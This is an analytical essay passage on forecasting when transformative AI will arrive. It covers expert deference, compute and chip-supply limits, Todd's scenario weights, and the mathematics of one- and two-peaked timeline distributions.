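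In Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski's *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Demski, an AI safety researcher, says his median forecast for superintelligence is decades away if he has recently been talking to Benson-Tilsen, and less than ten years away if he has been talking to Kokotajlo.

When forecasters copy each other, their agreement is less informative. If a hundred forecasters make errors with a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasters. Benson-Tilsen makes a similar complaint in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), calling the apparent consensus that AGI is less than a decade away "somewhat overconfident, and also somewhat unreal". So when experts share sources, the true uncertainty is larger than the spread of their dates.

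Shared incentives have the same effect. The heads of AI companies raise money on the promise of fast progress, and a bias they all share can't show up as disagreement among them. If only one camp has the bias, it increases the overall spread, but correcting that camp's dates or giving them less weight is a better remedy than widening the whole forecast, which would leave the bias in.

Deferring to experts also means choosing them. Todd (2025) says that there are no real experts on when AGI will arrive, only groups of experts with different weaknesses, and *why should i have opinions about ai timelines* (2026) argues that deciding who counts as an expert already takes a lot of judgement. The choice matters because forecasts differ so widely. In February 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Benson-Tilsen puts AGI by the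 end of 2030 at 0.5% to 1%. Weighting the two forecasts equally would give nearly 50%, which both forecasters would reject.

These two also show the limits of another of Ord's claims, that much of the disagreement between the early and late camps comes from people describing different parts of similar curves. That may well be true of people near the middle, but it can't explain why one of them is almost certain of transformative AI by 2030 and the other gives it at most a 1% chance, even allowing for some difference in how they define it.

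### Milestones that could come years apart

Part of the width could come from vagueness about what counts as transformative AI. One reader objected that Ord's three example milestones (AI that could take over, half of people permanently unemployable, technological progress at double the rate) differ a lot and that people will argue for years about whether each has happened, and wanted something measurable instead.

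Ord agreed that the milestones are vague and could be reached at different times. He kept them because he wants to know the deadline by which work on AI must have had its effect, and he knows of no precise test for that. A forecast of when remote jobs will be automated would be easier to check, but a planner would then also have to forecast how that automation relates to the deadline.

Other readers disagreed about the size of the gaps. One would have made three separate forecasts, and found it plausible that AI capable of taking over would come years after the other two milestones. Another expected the gap to be short, because AI that had made half of humanity unemployable would probably also be doing AI research far faster than people can.

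Ord's interval is nearly a century long, so a gap of five years hardly matters at the late end, but it matters a lot at the early end, where he puts 10% of his probability within three years. His answer is reasonable for someone choosing a career, but anyone preparing for early arrival needs to say which milestone they are preparing for.

Definitions also matter when mixing forecasts. If two experts give different dates because they have different events in mind, the gap between the dates isn't uncertainty about either event. Mixing Amodei's date for AI smarter than almost all humans with Erdil's date for the automation of remote work wouldn't produce a forecast of either one. The three forecasts from 2023 avoid this problem because all three people answered the same question.

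### A specialist who barely moves

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agrees that forecasts should be wide, if Kokotajlo's counts as wide. But his own dates are early. In his reply to Ord, he put the chance that AI research will be fully automated at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He doesn't think deferring to other experts would push these dates back much.

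Greenblatt usually states probabilities close to the ones he would hold without deferring to others, so that forecasters don't defer to each other's deference. When he takes other people's views into account, his distribution becomes a bit wider and its median somewhat later. Some of those people expect very early arrival, so deferring also raises his probability for the next few years.

Deferring to sceptics can greatly raise a forecaster's probability of late arrival without changing her probability of early arrival much. Suppose she gives 50% to arrival within five years and 5% to arrival after 2050, and then gives 30% weight to sceptics whose figures are 20% and 40%. Her chance of arrival within five years falls from 50% to 41%, while her chance of arrival after 2050 roughly triples, from 5% to 15.5%.

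Ord's figure for the next five years is 20%, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. They are forecasting different events, which may explain some of the gap, since AI research could be automated before the wider world changes much. The rest depends on how far a specialist should trust his own reasoning over that of his peers. Greenblatt thinks there are good arguments for his view but admits that they are neither clear-cut nor easy for others to follow. He may be right to rely on them, but an outsider who can't check them has more reason to do as Ord suggests.

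### Whether ignorance favours a late date

Benson-Tilsen argues for a wide forecast in a way that doesn't depend on peers. He says that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, and that there is no strong evidence that AI companies already have most of them. Someone without that evidence should be fairly uncertain about the date, and so should spread their probability over a long period.

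In his debate with Demski in mid-2025, he kept asking how Demski could be 50% to 60% confident of an early date, around 2030. He didn't think AI's ability to do more tasks every year was enough to justify that confidence. He thought much of the progress came from training on human writing, a one-time source of gains that companies had already used. He compared the trend to carriages pulled by one horse, then two, four and eight, which doesn't imply that horses will eventually pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only after people had several new ideas, and nobody could have predicted when those ideas would come by counting horses.

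Demski replied that companies had already changed their training methods twice when the old ones were yielding smaller gains, first to make chatbots in 2022 and then to make reasoning models in 2024. He also argued that AI could speed up research without being very creative. A professor's idea for a new kind of system might take graduate students 30 years to build, and a tool that cut this to a few weeks would let people try a huge number of neglected ideas.

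But when Demski went through what would have to happen before 2030, he found that one of two things had to be true. Either larger training runs would produce AI capable of major innovation on their own before the money ran out around 2028, or one or two more changes of training method would be enough to produce it. He wasn't sure either was plausible, and lowered his estimate to about 30%.

This gives Ord some support, because Demski became less confident in his forecast once he had to spell out the steps. The support is weak, because Demski says the people around him easily sway his views. And 30% is still higher than Ord's own figure for a similar period.

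Benson-Tilsen also needs to defend his estimate of 1% between mid-2025 and the end of 2030. If the annual chance stayed constant at that rate, the total would take almost four centuries to reach 50%. Unless he expects to wait that long, he must think the annual chance will rise steeply later, and ignorance alone doesn't justify that. He needs positive reasons to believe that the missing ideas exist and will take a long time to find. He does say that he would find it hard to argue with someone purely for saying 10%. Not knowing how far away transformative AI is should lower confidence that it is distant as much as confidence that it is near. Ord also starts from a lack of evidence, and he gets about 20% within five years.

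### Stating a wide forecast to non-specialists

Most people don't think in distributions. One reader told Ord that his friends seemed to find "between 2030 and 2040" uselessly vague, and that explaining a whole curve would take an hour. Ord proposed telling people that leading forecasters think transformative AI will probably arrive by 2040 and "can't rule out" its arrival by 2030.

That sentence is short and easy to remember, and it doesn't name a single year. Ord worries that if forecasters name a year and it passes uneventfully, the public may dismiss the whole group, and he expects some of this to happen to *AI 2027*. But "can't rule out" could mean 1% or 40%. "Probably" is somewhat strong for Ord himself, whose median is 2038, and wrong for the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who gave only about 20% by 2039. The sentence also leaves out the chance of a very long wait.

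Another reader suggested giving three dates, by which the chance of arrival would be 25%, 50% and 75%, just as American universities publish the range of their students' test scores. The first reader thought this would confuse nine out of ten people.

A forecast that gives the probability of transformative AI arriving in each of a few periods may be easier to follow than one that gives a date for each of a few probabilities, and it is harder to misuse. Ord fears that ministers who hear "nobody knows" will assume whichever date suits them, like a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before. Speakers should also name the people whose views they rely on instead of just saying "median 2040", as *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) recommends, so that listeners don't mistake one opinion repeated ten times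 for ten opinions.

A person who relies on Ord could say, "I'm relying on Toby Ord's forecast for AI powerful enough to take over the world and double the pace of technological progress. He thinks there's about a one in five chance it arrives within five years, an even chance it arrives by 2038, and a one in ten chance it takes more than a century."

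## The argument that it comes soon or much later

Ord's forecast covers a century partly because nobody knows how hard transformative AI is to build. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees that nobody knows, but thinks forecasters should spread their uncertainty over amounts of computing power instead of years. He used to doubt early dates because thinking one's own decade special seemed like a classic mistake. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he explains why he changed his mind, with the slogan "this decade or bust". AI companies are now increasing the computing power they use much faster than they will be able to after the early 2030s. If the amounts they reach by then are not enough, larger ones will take far longer to reach.

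### From computing power to an annual chance

Aschenbrenner measures progress in effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the computation raises effective compute tenfold. He expected about five tenfold increases in the four years to the end of 2027 and more than ten over the decade. Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, gave at most one and a half tenfold increases per decade.

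Much of this growth can happen only once. A million dollars used to be an outrageous amount to spend on one model. By 2030 a company may own a cluster of chips worth $100 billion or even $1 trillion, and after that its spending can't grow much faster than the economy. Chip designers have made large gains by specialising their chips for AI, but once chips are fully specialised, there is little more to gain this way. Progress in algorithms is harder to predict, but Aschenbrenner expects it to slow once most of the scientists who could work on AI already do.

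Slower growth lowers the annual chance of arrival in a simple way. Suppose a forecaster thinks each further tenfold increase has a probability *p* of being enough, if the earlier ones weren't. In a year with *g* tenfold increases,

annual chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*g*

Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute has a 10% chance of producing transformative AI. If compute grows tenfold a year, the annual chance is 10%. If each tenfold increase takes three years, the annual chance drops to about 3.5%, even though the forecaster thinks the problem is just as hard as before. This example assumes that every tenfold increase is equally likely to be enough. Someone who instead thinks the required amount is probably just above the 2030 level should still expect arrival in the 2030s, even if growth slows.

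Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, repeated the slogan in a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), but explained that he didn't really mean bust, only a lower probability per year, which is "less catchy". The compute used to train leading systems had grown more than fourfold a year, and he thought limits on chips, power and the size of the economy would end this growth by 2030. Progress would then depend mostly on algorithms, where researchers would already have found the easy improvements. The qualified version fits his own forecast better than the slogan does. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, which left an even chance that this crucial ability would arrive later, after the fast growth had ended.

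Benjamin Todd gives a more detailed version of the argument in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, published in March 2025 and he updated in October 2026. Todd argues that progress depends on whether AI can overcome limits on money, chips and researchers before they slow it down. It might earn enough to pay for its own expansion, or become good enough at research to make up for a shortage of people. He expects this to be settled between about 2028 and 2032. If AI can't contribute to AI research by then, he thinks the annual chance of reaching that point will fall substantially.

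### How long each input can keep growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Todd estimates that the total compute available to train and run AI grows threefold a year, because spending doubles and chips deliver 1.6 times as much computing power per dollar.

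The leading AI companies are expanding faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. They have room to grow because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. But taking a larger share is another gain that can happen only once. If the three companies' compute quadrupled every year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from 25% to 100% in about three years.

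Money is getting tighter, though something else may run out first. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies planned nearly $700 billion of capital spending this year, some of it on leases, power contracts and upkeep. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put AI capital spending close to $1 trillion a year. The next month, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would spend more on such investments in the third quarter than their operations brought in. They would then have to fund further growth from savings, lenders or investors. Three more doublings from $1 trillion would bring spending to $8 trillion a year, almost 8% of today's world output, so it can't keep doubling every year for long unless AI greatly enlarges the economy.

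Investors still seem willing to fund AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Customers are also paying more. Todd puts the leading AI companies' revenue at about $100 billion a year and says it has been growing 5.5-fold a year in 2026. Even if revenue only tripled each year, it would reach $10 trillion in about four years.

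Chips are a harder limit, because more money can't quickly produce more of them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all the world's leading AI chips. Until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for phone chips, so AI chip output could grow much faster than total chip output. AI chips now take up about half of that capacity. After one more doubling, their output could grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extremely complicated lithography machines that those factories need to print circuits onto silicon.

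Todd thinks that even at maximum output, ASML might supply only enough machines for chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. This figure isn't well established, as it comes from an interview remark by the chip analyst Dylan Patel and a forecast by the AI Futures Project. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* also predicts that lithography will slow the growth of compute before 2030, but it builds on the AI Futures Project's work and so adds little independent support. ASML doesn't seem to expect explosive growth, since in late 2024 it forecast that sales would rise 8–14% a year until 2030, according to ThePrint. IO+'s *ASML sees AI influencing every stage* also quotes its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as saying that demand for chips is "clearly outpacing supply".

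Electricity is a less certain limit. If AI chips keep selling at today's rate, Todd expects them to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. A further tenfold expansion by 2030 would raise that to 40%, and regulators or a shortage of skilled workers might keep the country from building enough power plants. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report for Google DeepMind, projected that AI's energy use would grow much more slowly, 1.6-fold a year, and that AI data centres would reach 1.2% of world demand by 2030. Power would become the main obstacle only if chip production grew much faster than Todd expects ASML to allow.

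The supply of researchers may last a little longer. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress requires an exponentially growing workforce. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in March 2025. If it kept growing at that pace, it would have 30,000 by about 2029 and 300,000 by about 2033. Not all of these people do research, and Todd admits it is hard to say who counts. He thinks the research workforce can easily keep growing until the end of the decade, but that its growth will probably slow in the early 2030s unless AI can do researchers' work by then.

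Companies are also running short of text to train on. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates that a very large model trained in 2026 could use 400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web, had about 240 trillion before 2023. Companies partly get around this by having models solve problems with checkable answers and training the next model on the correct solutions. Generating this data takes compute, so companies depend on compute even more.

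### When growth would slow

Todd expects the growth of compute to start slowing after 2028. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI found no compelling reason for current trends to stop before 2030. The compute used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. On that trend, the largest models of 2030 would use a thousand times as much compute as those of 2025, in clusters costing about $200 billion. Epoch AI thought the most likely reasons for a slowdown before 2030 were nervous investors, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

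The same figures suggest that the trend can't continue much beyond 2030. In 2025, a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while it ran. Epoch AI expected total capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year, or 64-fold over five years. In 2030, a training run a thousand times larger that took no longer would need about 40% of the world's AI chips.

Companies can't make training runs much longer. Epoch AI found that runs had lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs had contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, partly because a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. If the trend continues, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027. In a 2025 podcast, Epoch AI researchers Sevilla and Edelman estimated that without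 longer runs, training compute would grow 2.5- to 3-fold a year instead of fivefold.

All such projections are very uncertain. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, an earlier Epoch AI analysis, estimated that chip supply in 2030 would allow a training run between 5,000 and 300,000 times larger than GPT-4's. The top of that range is 60 times the bottom, a difference equal to more than four years of growth at the present rate.

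Construction times could slow growth even if nothing runs out. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in September 2025, Epoch AI argues that investors won't commit a trillion dollars at once when the returns are so uncertain. They will pay for one expansion, see what it earns, and then decide about the next. Larger expansions take longer:

| A company's investment in compute | What it has to wait for | Years from plan to use |
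|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 0.5 |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time, although another passage gives eight months, or possibly four. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times move the date to about 2035. The 2035 date depends on delays building up from one expansion to the next. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would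 move the date only to about 2032.

There has been little sign of this slowdown so far. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing power in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. OpenAI's spending on compute is now growing threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the lead-time estimate. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while projects of that size usually take one to two years. But all these expansions could draw on existing chip factories, and the longest delays come when companies need new ones.

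### What slower growth would do to progress

In Todd's scenario, the number of chips grows by 20% a year and each chip improves by 30% a year. Compute would then grow by about 50% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56), whereas recently it has grown three- to fivefold a year. He estimates that progress that used to take two years would take three to five. If the research workforce also stopped growing quickly, the same progress might take five to seven years.

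A rough calculation gives similar results. On Todd's figures for recent years, training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 12-fold a year, or 144-fold in two years. If compute growth falls to 1.56-fold a year and algorithms keep improving at the same pace, a 144-fold increase takes about 3.2 years. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth, it takes about 6.2 years. So the length of the delay depends largely on whether algorithms can keep improving quickly when compute growth slows.

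Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that they can't. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that AI can complete. Their model has two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) · *E*^*λ*

Here *Y* is the time horizon, *C* the compute used for training, *A* the efficiency of algorithms and *E* the compute used for experiments. The first equation makes the time horizon depend only on effective compute. In the second, experiments improve algorithms, and a positive *β* means that each further percentage gain is harder to find. When *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* soon settles at *λ*/*β* times that rate. If *F* is a power law with exponent *γ*, and training and experiments each take a constant share of compute, then

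growth rate of *Y* = *γ*(1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of compute

If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. It falls by about 45% instead if we also account for the work of a growing number of human researchers.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with training compute roughly as the power law predicts, but levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The researchers don't consider this evidence decisive.

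They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that can do them with 80% success arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens during the slowdown. If the levelling off in the test is real, the delays grow further, and the delay for week-long tasks at 50% success is seven years instead of two.

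These dates rest on Whitfill and colleagues' doubling time of seven months for time horizons, but since 2024 it has been closer to four. Computing capacity hasn't grown correspondingly faster, so something else must have contributed. Todd credits reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024, so companies could expand it much faster than their total compute. It now uses most of the training compute, so from now on it can grow only about as fast as the total.

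Even so, the faster trend means that AI will have advanced further before any slowdown begins. Todd puts the time horizon at 80% success at about three hours in September 2026. If that horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach a working month by about autumn 2028, roughly when OpenAI's projected growth starts to slow. The seven-year delay for month-long tasks would then mostly disappear, and the long delays would instead affect projects that take people years.

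### Todd's scenarios and their weights

Todd condenses the argument into three scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | AI with transformative effects arrives within a few years, perhaps even next year | 40% |
| Medium | Progress starts to slow around 2029, but AI is close enough by then to get there before 2036 | 30% |
| Long, and all others | AI masters well-defined tasks but not long, messy work, and the world might look fairly normal for decades | 30% |

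The weights assume no major pause in development. Todd calls them very rough and says they can "move around by 25 percentage points depending on the day", so the chance of the fast scenario could be anywhere from 15% to 65%. The boundaries between scenarios are loose too. In the medium scenario, companies automate coding in the early 2030s, but AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything could take another three to ten years, which might be well after 2036.

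Taken at face value, the weights imply a much gentler decline than the slogan does. If "fast" means before 2030 and "medium" means from 2030 to 2035, the annual chance is about 15% until the end of 2029 and about 11% in the six years after that. A steep fall comes only later. If half of the remaining 30% arrived over the following twenty years, the annual chance in that period would be between 3% and 4%. Todd's median would be around 2031, when he expects the slowdown to have begun, and "soon or much later" leaves out the 30% he gives to the first half of the 2030s. (A falling annual chance also doesn't by itself give a forecast two peaks.)

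### Whether the limits would hold

Rising revenue could pay to remove some of the limits. TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the past five years, and it could invest far more if AI brought in trillions. But a new chip factory takes four to five years to build, so one funded by 2028 revenue wouldn't produce chips until 2032 or 2033. To prevent a slowdown, TSMC and ASML would have to expand before the revenue existed. Revenue therefore seems more likely to shorten the slow period than to prevent it, and growth might pick up again in the mid-2030s.

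The slowdown would probably also be gradual, because the inputs reach their limits at different times. Training runs stop getting longer around 2027, lithography might become the main constraint in 2029, and the workforce could keep growing into the 2030s. Even growth of 50% a year would multiply compute 58-fold over a decade, as much as four and a half years at the present rate. If transformative AI needs only slightly more compute than companies can afford in 2030, the extra wait would be a few years rather than decades.

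New techniques have repeatedly replaced fading ones, as Demski pointed out to Benson-Tilsen, and Todd expects at least one more such advance by 2030. Researchers have also predicted the end of scaling too early before. In a study that predates today's models, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected researchers to rely less on increasing compute and turn to methods for specific applications, citing the protein-folding system AlphaFold. Companies instead put vastly more compute into general models. But Todd attributes the steady supply of new techniques to growth in compute and talent, so the record is weak evidence about a period when both grow slowly.

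Algorithms might also improve without more compute, especially if AI takes over AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, finds a good chance that a shortage of compute wouldn't hold back such progress. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites some evidence that new algorithms depend on growing compute, but calls this a key uncertainty. Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI doesn't speed up AI research, so the delays they project apply only as long as any such speedup stays small.

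A more basic objection is that the chance of arrival may depend on the size of the inputs rather than their growth rate. Suppose transformative AI needs one or two unpredictable ideas, and each researcher has a small chance of finding one each year. The annual chance then depends on the number of researchers. That number would be at a record high in the 2030s even if it had stopped growing, so the annual chance would level off at its peak instead of falling. Todd could reply that ideas get harder to find, which *β* represents in the equations above. But *β* describes the average difficulty of many small gains in efficiency, and it may not apply to an idea such as how to let AI learn on the job. Todd's argument is strongest for people who think present methods mainly need more compute, and weaker for those who think something is missing.

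### Observations that would bear it out by 2032

The forecast about inputs is the easiest part of the argument to check. If Todd is right, yearly growth in the computing power of new AI chips should fall from about 2.5-fold towards 1.5-fold between 2028 and 2032. Over the same period, AI's share of advanced chip production should level off, and the supply of lithography machines should become the main limit on how fast factories expand. If growth is still above twofold in 2032, the limits were weaker than he thought, and the period in which transformative AI has a high chance of arriving each year will have lasted longer.

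AI's abilities should then improve more slowly too. If time horizons follow compute, their doubling time should lengthen from about four months to eight or ten. Measuring this will take new tests, since the best models are already too capable for METR's original tasks. If compute growth slows but AI keeps improving at the old pace, then algorithmic progress doesn't need growing compute, and the argument's main premise is false. If progress stalls while compute is still growing fast, later dates become more likely, but because of some weakness in present methods rather than a shortage of inputs.

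Whether transformative AI has arrived by 2032 is much weaker evidence. If it comes in 2029, nobody will find out whether the annual chance would have fallen in the 2030s. If it hasn't come by the end of 2032, that fits Todd's view, but it also fits a constant 5% annual chance, which gives a 73% probability that it won't have arrived by then. If governments or companies pause development before then, growth in compute and abilities may slow without testing any of these limits.

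## When a forecast has two peaks, and how waiting changes it

If the only change is that computing power grows more slowly, the forecast curve has one hump around 2030, followed by a long tail. The phrase "this decade or bust" suggests a second hump much later. Two invented forecasts show the difference, both starting in January 2027 with transformative AI not yet here.

### A falling annual chance

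The first forecast gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2031 and a 3% chance in each later year, if it hasn't already arrived. The probability that it hasn't arrived by the end of 2031 is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that it arrives by then. The probability that it hasn't arrived then shrinks by 3% a year, falling to 50% in the middle of 2037, which is the median arrival date, and to 10% only in 2090.

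The probability that transformative AI arrives in a given year is that year's annual chance multiplied by the probability that it hasn't arrived earlier. This gives 10% for 2027, 6.6% for 2031, 1.8% for 2032 and 1.0% for 2050. The curve drops abruptly at the start of 2032 and then declines slowly. More than half of the total probability lies after 2031, but it is spread too thinly to form a second peak.

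Patel, who repeated Aschenbrenner's slogan, seems to have this shape in mind, since he also calls AGI timelines "very lognormal". In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the waiting time itself has a single peak and a long tail on the late side.

The median of such a forecast is fragile. Changing only the annual chance for the first five years gives:

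| Annual chance, 2027–2031 | Chance of arrival by the end of 2031 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 34% | Early 2041 |
| 10% | 41% | Mid-2037 |
| 13% | 50% | End of 2031 |

Hardly anyone could justify choosing 10% over 8% or 13%, yet the median moves by about nine years across the table. This is because the curve is low in the late 2030s. Only about 1.5% of the probability falls in each year around 2037, so adding one percentage point to the early years, or taking one away, moves the median by eight months. In the last row, where the median is at the end of 2031, the curve is much higher and one point moves the median by about seven weeks.

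So comparing medians can make a disagreement look much larger than it is. Two people can have medians of 2031 and 2041 while differing by only 16 percentage points about the next five years and agreeing completely about every year after that.

### Two scenarios and two peaks

The second forecast gives equal weight to two scenarios. Each is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with about two thirds of its probability within one standard deviation of its centre. The early scenario is centred on the start of 2032 with a standard deviation of 2 years, and the late one on the start of 2047 with a standard deviation of 6 years.

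This curve does have two peaks. It reaches about 10% a year in 2032, falls to 1.2% a year in 2037, and climbs back to 3.3% a year in 2047. Doubling both standard deviations, to 4 and 12 years, almost removes the second peak:

| Period | Probability with standard deviations of 2 and 6 years | Probability with standard deviations of 4 and 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 8% | 19% |
| 2030–2034 | 40% | 27% |
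| 2035–2039 | 8% | 16% |
| 2040–2044 | 12% | 9% |
| 2045–2049 | 16% | 8% |
| 2050–2054 | 11% | 7% |
| 2055 or later | 5% | 13% |

In the wider version, the low point between the peaks comes in 2044 and is only about 0.2% lower than the second peak, in 2046. Nobody would notice it on a graph. If the standard deviations grow slightly more, to 4.1 and 12.3 years, the second peak disappears. (The wider version also puts almost 8% before 2027, which a real forecaster would have to remove.)

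Both versions have the same median, October 2035, which in the narrow version is on the way down into the lull.

The median is also unstable here. If the early scenario has 60% of the weight instead of half, the median is late 2033, and if it has 40%, the median is early 2041. One persuasive conversation can therefore move the median of someone torn between the two scenarios by seven years. This may be partly why Demski's median depends so much on whom he last talked to. His opinion of the early scenario may be changing by much less than his median suggests.

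### How far apart the scenarios must be

A mixture of two normal curves with equal weight and equal width has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002) prove this in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*. A normal curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its centre and upwards farther out. Halfway between the centres, one curve falls as fast as the other rises, so their sum is level. If the centres are more than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend upwards at this midpoint, which makes it a low point with a peak on each side. If the centres are closer, both curves bend downwards there, and the midpoint is the top of a single peak.

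Adding a normal curve for men's heights to one for women's gives a single peak, although several statistics textbooks say that the combined heights form two. In American survey data for people in their twenties, the average man was 5.2 inches taller than the average woman, and the standard deviations were 2.9 and 2.75 inches. With those standard deviations, the averages would have to differ by about 6.1 inches to produce two peaks.

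Unequal weights usually increase the separation needed to produce two peaks. With a 70:30 split and equal widths, the centres have to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. If the widths differ moderately, the minimum separation is usually somewhat more than the sum of the two standard deviations. The second peak is still hard to see when the separation is only just above the minimum. Equally weighted curves of equal width need to be about three standard deviations apart for the low point between the peaks to be 36% below them.

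This condition is hard for AI forecasts to meet. Suppose someone is equally unsure about the date in each scenario and centres them 15 years apart. For the forecast to have two peaks, each scenario's standard deviation must be less than 7.5 years, so its 80% interval must be narrower than about 19 years. That may be realistic for the early scenario, because the spending and construction plans behind it are already public, but it is hard to see how anyone could date a scientific breakthrough that precisely. Most people who describe their forecast as two-peaked probably have one peak and a long tail, unless they think the two scenarios are many decades apart.

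A chart of many people's answers can also show peaks that don't correspond to separate groups. Schilling and colleagues reproduce a 1914 photograph of 175 students lined up by height, which shows two peaks even though all the students are men. In a more recent class, the heights male students reported for themselves clustered at exactly six feet. Researchers who have to name an arrival year may likewise prefer round years like 2030 or 2050 to 2037, so a chart of their answers could have two peaks even if they don't belong to two camps.

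### What would make the annual chance rise again

The probability of arrival at a given moment is *f* = *hS*, where *h* is the annual chance and *S* is the probability that arrival hasn't come yet. *S* can only fall, so *f* can rise only if *h* rises fast enough to make up for it. The exact condition is that *h* grows by more than *h*² a year. In yearly steps, next year has a higher probability than this year if

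next year's annual chance > *h* / (1 − *h*)

At an annual chance of 3%, the threshold is 3.09%, so even a slight recovery in that chance makes the curve turn upwards, though a noticeable peak requires a larger one. If the annual chance stops falling but doesn't recover, the curve keeps sinking, as in the first example.

Suppose the annual chance in that example rises from 3% to 8% in 2042 and stays there. The probability of arrival in a single year then jumps from 1.3% for 2041 to 3.5% for 2042, and the forecast has a real second peak. The median is still in mid-2037, now in the low stretch between the two peaks, while the date by which arrival is 90% likely moves from 2090 to 2059.

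The forecaster needs a reason for the rise. Researchers might find a new method after present ones stall, spend a decade getting it to work, and then scale it up as quickly as companies have scaled language models. A new wave of chip factories might also produce the rise with present methods. In either case, she needs some idea of when the rise would happen. If the new method could mature at any time between 2035 and 2100, averaging over those dates smooths away the second peak, even though each possible future contains a sharp rise.

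The LessWrong discussion *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise* shows how easily people confuse these shapes. The person who started it described someone who thinks AGI is likely before 2050, but who would conclude, if it hadn't arrived by then, that it is impossible, that it needs far more advanced technology, or that civilisation has collapsed. The same person correctly pointed out that, for any distribution except the exponential, non-arrival changes what one should expect from then on. So revising a forecast in this way after decades without AGI can't show that the forecast had two peaks. The first example above has only one peak, and non-arrival changes its expectations too.

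One participant called their own timeline bumpy. If ordinary progress in deep learning is enough, they saw a bump within the next two decades. If there is a big roadblock, only a major scientific breakthrough would remove it, and that adds no bump because the breakthrough "could've happened yesterday". Simulating a whole human brain might create another bump, but they didn't know where to put it. Without a date for the brain simulation, the forecast has one peak on top of a low, nearly flat line.

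Another participant doubted that anyone could choose a sensible distribution for an event that happens only once, and guessed at a power law but had no idea what its exponent would be. Under the simplest power law, each year is less likely than the one before, and the median remaining wait equals the time people have already waited. If the wait began with the 1956 conference that founded the field, the median arrival date is 2096 as of 2026, and moves to 2116 if transformative AI has not arrived by 2036.

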